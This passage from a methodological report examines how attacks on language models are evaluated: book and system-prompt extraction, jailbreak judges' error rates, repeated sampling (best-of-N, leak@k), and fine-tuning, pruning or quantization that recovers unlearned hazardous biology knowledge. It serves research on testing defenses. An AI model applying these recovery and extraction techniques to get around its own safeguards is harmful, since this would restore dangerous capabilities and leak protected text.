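If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high, the p-value is 0.005. A tester would then count the passage as memorized at an accepted false-positive rate of 1%, but not at 0.1%. Copying and lucky guessing raise the controls' scores too, so they don't produce false claims as long as the controls are comparable. A passage that fails the test may still be in the model, because another prompt might bring it out.

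Finding control text that a model hasn't seen takes work. As a control for *The Hunger Games*, the researchers chose a newer novel in the same series, but it quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. They had to remove the quotations first.

With system prompts, the main danger is that the model invents an answer. If a customer asks the shop's assistant for its instructions, it might reply that it has to be polite and recommend suitable products, which would resemble almost any shop's prompt. A tester can run the same attack on the model without the prompt and compare that reply with the real prompt too. Any similarity between those two can't come from a leak. The similarity of 0.48 that Nayan and colleagues measured behind a filter would be easier to interpret next to such a baseline. Repeating each query, as Yang and colleagues did, catches inventions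 that change between tries but not a stock answer that the model always gives. A random code like Serpa and colleagues' avoids the problem, because no model could guess it.

Tests of unlearning need to ensure that the attack prompt doesn't give away the answer. Che and colleagues required each adversarial prompt to work on any question, so that it couldn't contain the answer to a particular one. They also attacked the original model, before any unlearning, and the best prompt attack raised its accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 70% to 75%. A gain of a few points on an unlearned model may therefore come from better use of knowledge that was still accessible, rather than from recovering unlearned knowledge.

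### How often jailbreak judges are wrong

A refused answer often has no original to compare it with, so someone has to judge the reply. Suppose the tutoring model says that 347 × 28 is 9,616. It hasn't refused, but the correct answer is 9,716, so the pupil still doesn't have it. Early jailbreak studies often counted a reply as a success if it didn't open with a standard refusal phrase, and that rule would count this wrong answer too.

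*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automated judges with human verdicts on two sets of replies. Five of the judges ran on the same language model, so differences between them came mainly from their methods. The first set had 400 replies, including refusals. The second had 330 non-refusal replies from GPT-4o mini, and people had marked 73 of them as successful jailbreaks.

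The most accurate judge, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. JADES and the first set come from the same team, but JADES was also the most accurate on the second set. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, came next, matching people's verdicts on 89.5% and 93.0%.

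JailbreakBench, which relies on a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but a judge that called every reply a failure would have agreed on 78%. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench counted about 85 replies as successes, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancel out, the measured success rate would be 26% instead of 22%, even though about 48 individual verdicts were wrong.

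Failures that the judge counts as successes matter most when real successes are rare. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time and the judge counts 5.8% of failures as successes, the measured success rate will be about 6.7%, even if the judge catches every real success. A comparison between two well-defended models could then reflect the judge's mistakes more than the models' behavior.

### How much of a book did the models recite?

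A dispute about memorized books is also mainly about which criterion to use. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. If that is right, people could use a company's fine-tuning service to extract most of a novel.

The researchers divided each of 81 books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length. They fine-tuned the models on some of the books to expand the summaries into the original text. Then they gave the models summaries of excerpts from the other books and measured coverage, which counts any run of at least five matching words in 100 replies per excerpt. They discarded any five-word stretch that also appeared in the prompt, to avoid counting phrases copied from the summary.

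Cooper argues that this procedure can't support the headline figure. Five words is far fewer than the usual 37, and a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. The models also wrote about 100 times as much text as each book contains, so phrases had many opportunities to match by chance.

Cooper's other main objection is that the summaries could leak the text. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk down to a marsh, a model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of the book without having memorized it. Discarding five-word overlaps doesn't catch this, because the summary supplied the words separately. The published code also instructed GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order.

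Some of the paper's own results support the criticism. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but the longest run of matching words stayed at 18. Cooper also found 24 combinations of book and model with 20% to 51% coverage in which no reply matched more than 20 words of its excerpt.

The paper's current version addresses part of the criticism by including a breakdown by length, which Cooper had described as missing. The breakdown is for the experiments in which the models were fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on other authors, where coverage averaged 48.5%.

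| Length of matching run | Share of the covered words |
|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% |

Runs of 50 words or more therefore covered only about 3% of an average book. Even if every run of 20 to 49 words met the 37-word standard, the total would stay below 6%. But GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of at least 50 words. Rearranging a summary can't plausibly produce matches that long, and Cooper accepts that the paper's long runs are genuine extraction.

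The current version also has a control for chance. When the researchers compared 30 of the books with what the models had written from summaries of unrelated books, coverage averaged 11.1%, against 35.2% with summaries of the right books. Common phrases explain part of the coverage, but this control can't detect leakage, because a summary of an unrelated book doesn't supply the right names and events. The paper also reports almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembles its excerpt and the longest match the models produced. This is evidence against leakage in the long matches, but leakage is most likely in the short ones.

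Running the whole procedure on novels published after the models' training, as Cooper asks, would settle the matter. If coverage of those novels were 30%, an average of 35.2% would be nearly meaningless. Without that test, the paper provides good evidence that fine-tuning brings out long memorized passages from some books, but the 85–90% figure doesn't measure how much of a book a model has memorized.

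Cooper also criticizes the paper for not reporting its costs, and estimates that generating the GPT-4o replies alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. For that price, a buyer would get scattered fragments that only someone with the book could put in order. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. Lemley has represented defendants in some of the more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI.

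### Counting attempts

Chat software usually picks each token partly at random, so a prompt that fails many times can still succeed later. If an output has probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

An output with a probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000.

Many tests miss such outputs because they use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so gives the same reply every time. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared greedy decoding with several kinds of random sampling. Greedy decoding extracted more training passages on the first try, but random sampling overtook it after 3 to 81 tries per passage (about 20 or fewer in all but one case).

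*Leak@k* (2025) applies the same idea to unlearning, by measuring how leakage grows as an attacker draws k replies. Earlier work had sampled many replies but reported the average leakage per reply, which understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If an unlearned model gives the forgotten answer 1% of the time, an attacker who draws 200 replies has an 87% chance of getting it at least once. The paper also finds that once a model samples the first token of a forgotten answer, it becomes much more confident about the rest.

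Best-of-N, the jailbreak Ahmed and colleagues used before extracting books, also repeats the request, but changes the wording each time. These three methods measure much the same thing, the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts.

| Method | Target | What varies between attempts | How researchers find the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic extraction | One exact passage | The random choice of tokens | They multiply the probabilities of its tokens |
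| leak@k | A forgotten answer | The random choice of tokens | They sample replies and score each one |
| Best-of-N | Any reply that complies | The wording of the request and the choice of tokens | They sample replies and have a judge mark each one |

Researchers can study far rarer outputs with probabilistic extraction than with the other two methods. Multiplying token probabilities gives the exact probability of a passage, even one too rare to sample in practice. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, an attacker sending a thousand queries a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe to generate the passage. A refused answer could have countless acceptable wordings, so researchers have to estimate its probability by sampling, and they can learn little from 10,000 samples about outputs much rarer than one in 10,000.

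Averages over many targets can mislead in all three. Suppose a model never answers half of the harmful requests in a test and answers the other half 2% of the time. Its average compliance is 1%, from which the formula would predict almost certain success after 1,000 attempts, but the attacker would succeed on only half of the requests. Testers should apply the formula to each target separately and then average the results.

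Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts one failed attempt in a thousand as a success, and its mistakes are independent, then a model that never complies will still appear to comply in 63% of tests with 1,000 attempts each. Searching 100 replies for five-word matches has the same problem. One remedy is to have a person check the reply that counted as a success, which is practical because there is only one per target.

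### What a failed attack can prove

If N independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below about 3/N. After 1,000 failures, p could still be almost 0.3%, and a service that received a million such requests could produce nearly 3,000 unwanted replies. This limit applies only to the attack the tester tried.

An attack can also recover less than a direct question, so a tester who runs only attacks may underestimate what a model knows. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with SimNPO answered 45.6% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, but only 41.4% under the most successful jailbreak.

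Fixed sets of attacks become less informative over time because developers train against them. A test limited to fixed disguises would have made Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 look nearly perfect, although some adaptive attacks still worked on them.

But an adaptive attack isn't always stronger than a simple one. Xiao and colleagues' adaptive attack on their own unlearning method sometimes did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A fair test therefore includes both simple and adaptive attacks and reports the most successful attack's result for each target.

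### Predicting new attacks by changing the model

Nobody can test a model against attacks that don't exist yet. Engineers design buildings to withstand heavier loads than they expect, and Che and colleagues apply the same idea to models. They attack a model's weights and activations directly, which they call tampering, and test whether the results predict how well the model will resist attacks made through prompts.

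The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions from their experiment on 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It includes the original model and the best version from each of four unlearning methods, out of the eight tested. Guessing would score 25%. PB&J is a method that edits activations.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
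| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An attacker often needed fewer than the 16 steps of fine-tuning. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

Fine-tuning had matched or beaten the best prompt attack on all but one of the models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute then checked this result with an attack that they kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, though the estimate will sometimes be too low.

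Tampering results also helped predict which models would resist prompt attacks. Models that held up against pruning, which removes selected weights, or against fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to hold up against prompt attacks, including the secret one. With four attacks as predictors, adding tampering results modestly raised the correlation with the worst prompt attack, from 0.77 to 0.83.

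The 65 models behind these results are far from independent. Nearly all are successive versions from eight training runs, and all derive from the same small model. In Che and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

Fine-tuning doesn't set an upper limit on memorized text either, since Nasr and colleagues' attack probably left much of what LLaMA2-Chat had memorized hidden.

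### What a common protocol could share

HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, is a partial precedent because it tests both harmful requests and requests for copyrighted text, but it judges them differently. A classifier built from Llama 2 13B decides whether a reply carries out a harmful request, and a separate check compares copyrighted output with the original. The classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set of replies.

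A protocol for all four attacks could follow the same pattern, with common rules for running the tests and separate rules for judging the output. The common rules could cover:

- **Access and effort.** Testers state what the attacker can reach, how many attempts each target gets and what they cost.
- **A plain request.** They ask directly before attacking, so the attack gets credit only for what it adds.
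- **A comparison.** They run the same attack where the hidden material is absent, if such a case exists.
- **Results by number of attempts.** They report the share of targets recovered after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts.
- **Usefulness.** They check what the defense has cost, since a model that can no longer write a sentence will keep every secret.

Che and colleagues combine the last of these with forgetting in a single score:

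(fall in hazardous accuracy − fall in usefulness) / (original hazardous accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

TAR reduced accuracy on hazardous biology by 42 points, but the model's usefulness fell by 38 points on a combined scale. Its score is (42 − 38) / 45, or about 0.09, where 1 would be perfect. Researchers could use the same numerator for other defenses by replacing accuracy on hazardous questions with the success rate of the relevant attack. Average usefulness can still miss damage in a narrow area, so testers should include harmless questions close to the protected subject.

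The comparison is harder to standardize. A test for a memorized book can use a newer book as the comparison, a test for a system prompt can use another company's prompt, and a test for an unlearned fact can use a model that never learned it. There is no obvious comparison for a refused answer that the model composes, such as the product of 347 and 28, because any model that can multiply could produce it. The lack of a comparison matters little to a developer who only wants to prevent the reply.

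Tampering can't be a common test either, because a system prompt isn't in the weights. For the other three attacks, testing with tampering is essential if users can download or fine-tune the model. It can also be worthwhile if users reach the model only through text, since a successful attack may mean that a prompt nobody has found yet would work too. Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, is worth testing separately. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists it among the known ways to recover unlearned knowledge, so someone who only wants to run a model on a cheaper computer might undo the unlearning by accident.

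Unlearning also needs a test of whether the edit changed the right knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, before and after unlearning, on the material to be forgotten, closely related material and unrelated text. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the 12 methods tested barely changed this sensitivity on the hazardous material they were meant to remove. RMU changed it by 7.1% on the hazardous material, 6.0% on the related material and 0.2% on unrelated text. The difference between the first two figures is within the margin of error, so RMU may have affected harmless knowledge of the subject about as much as its target. This fits the damage that *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* found on harmless biology questions. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that even a large change doesn't prove that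 the knowledge is gone.
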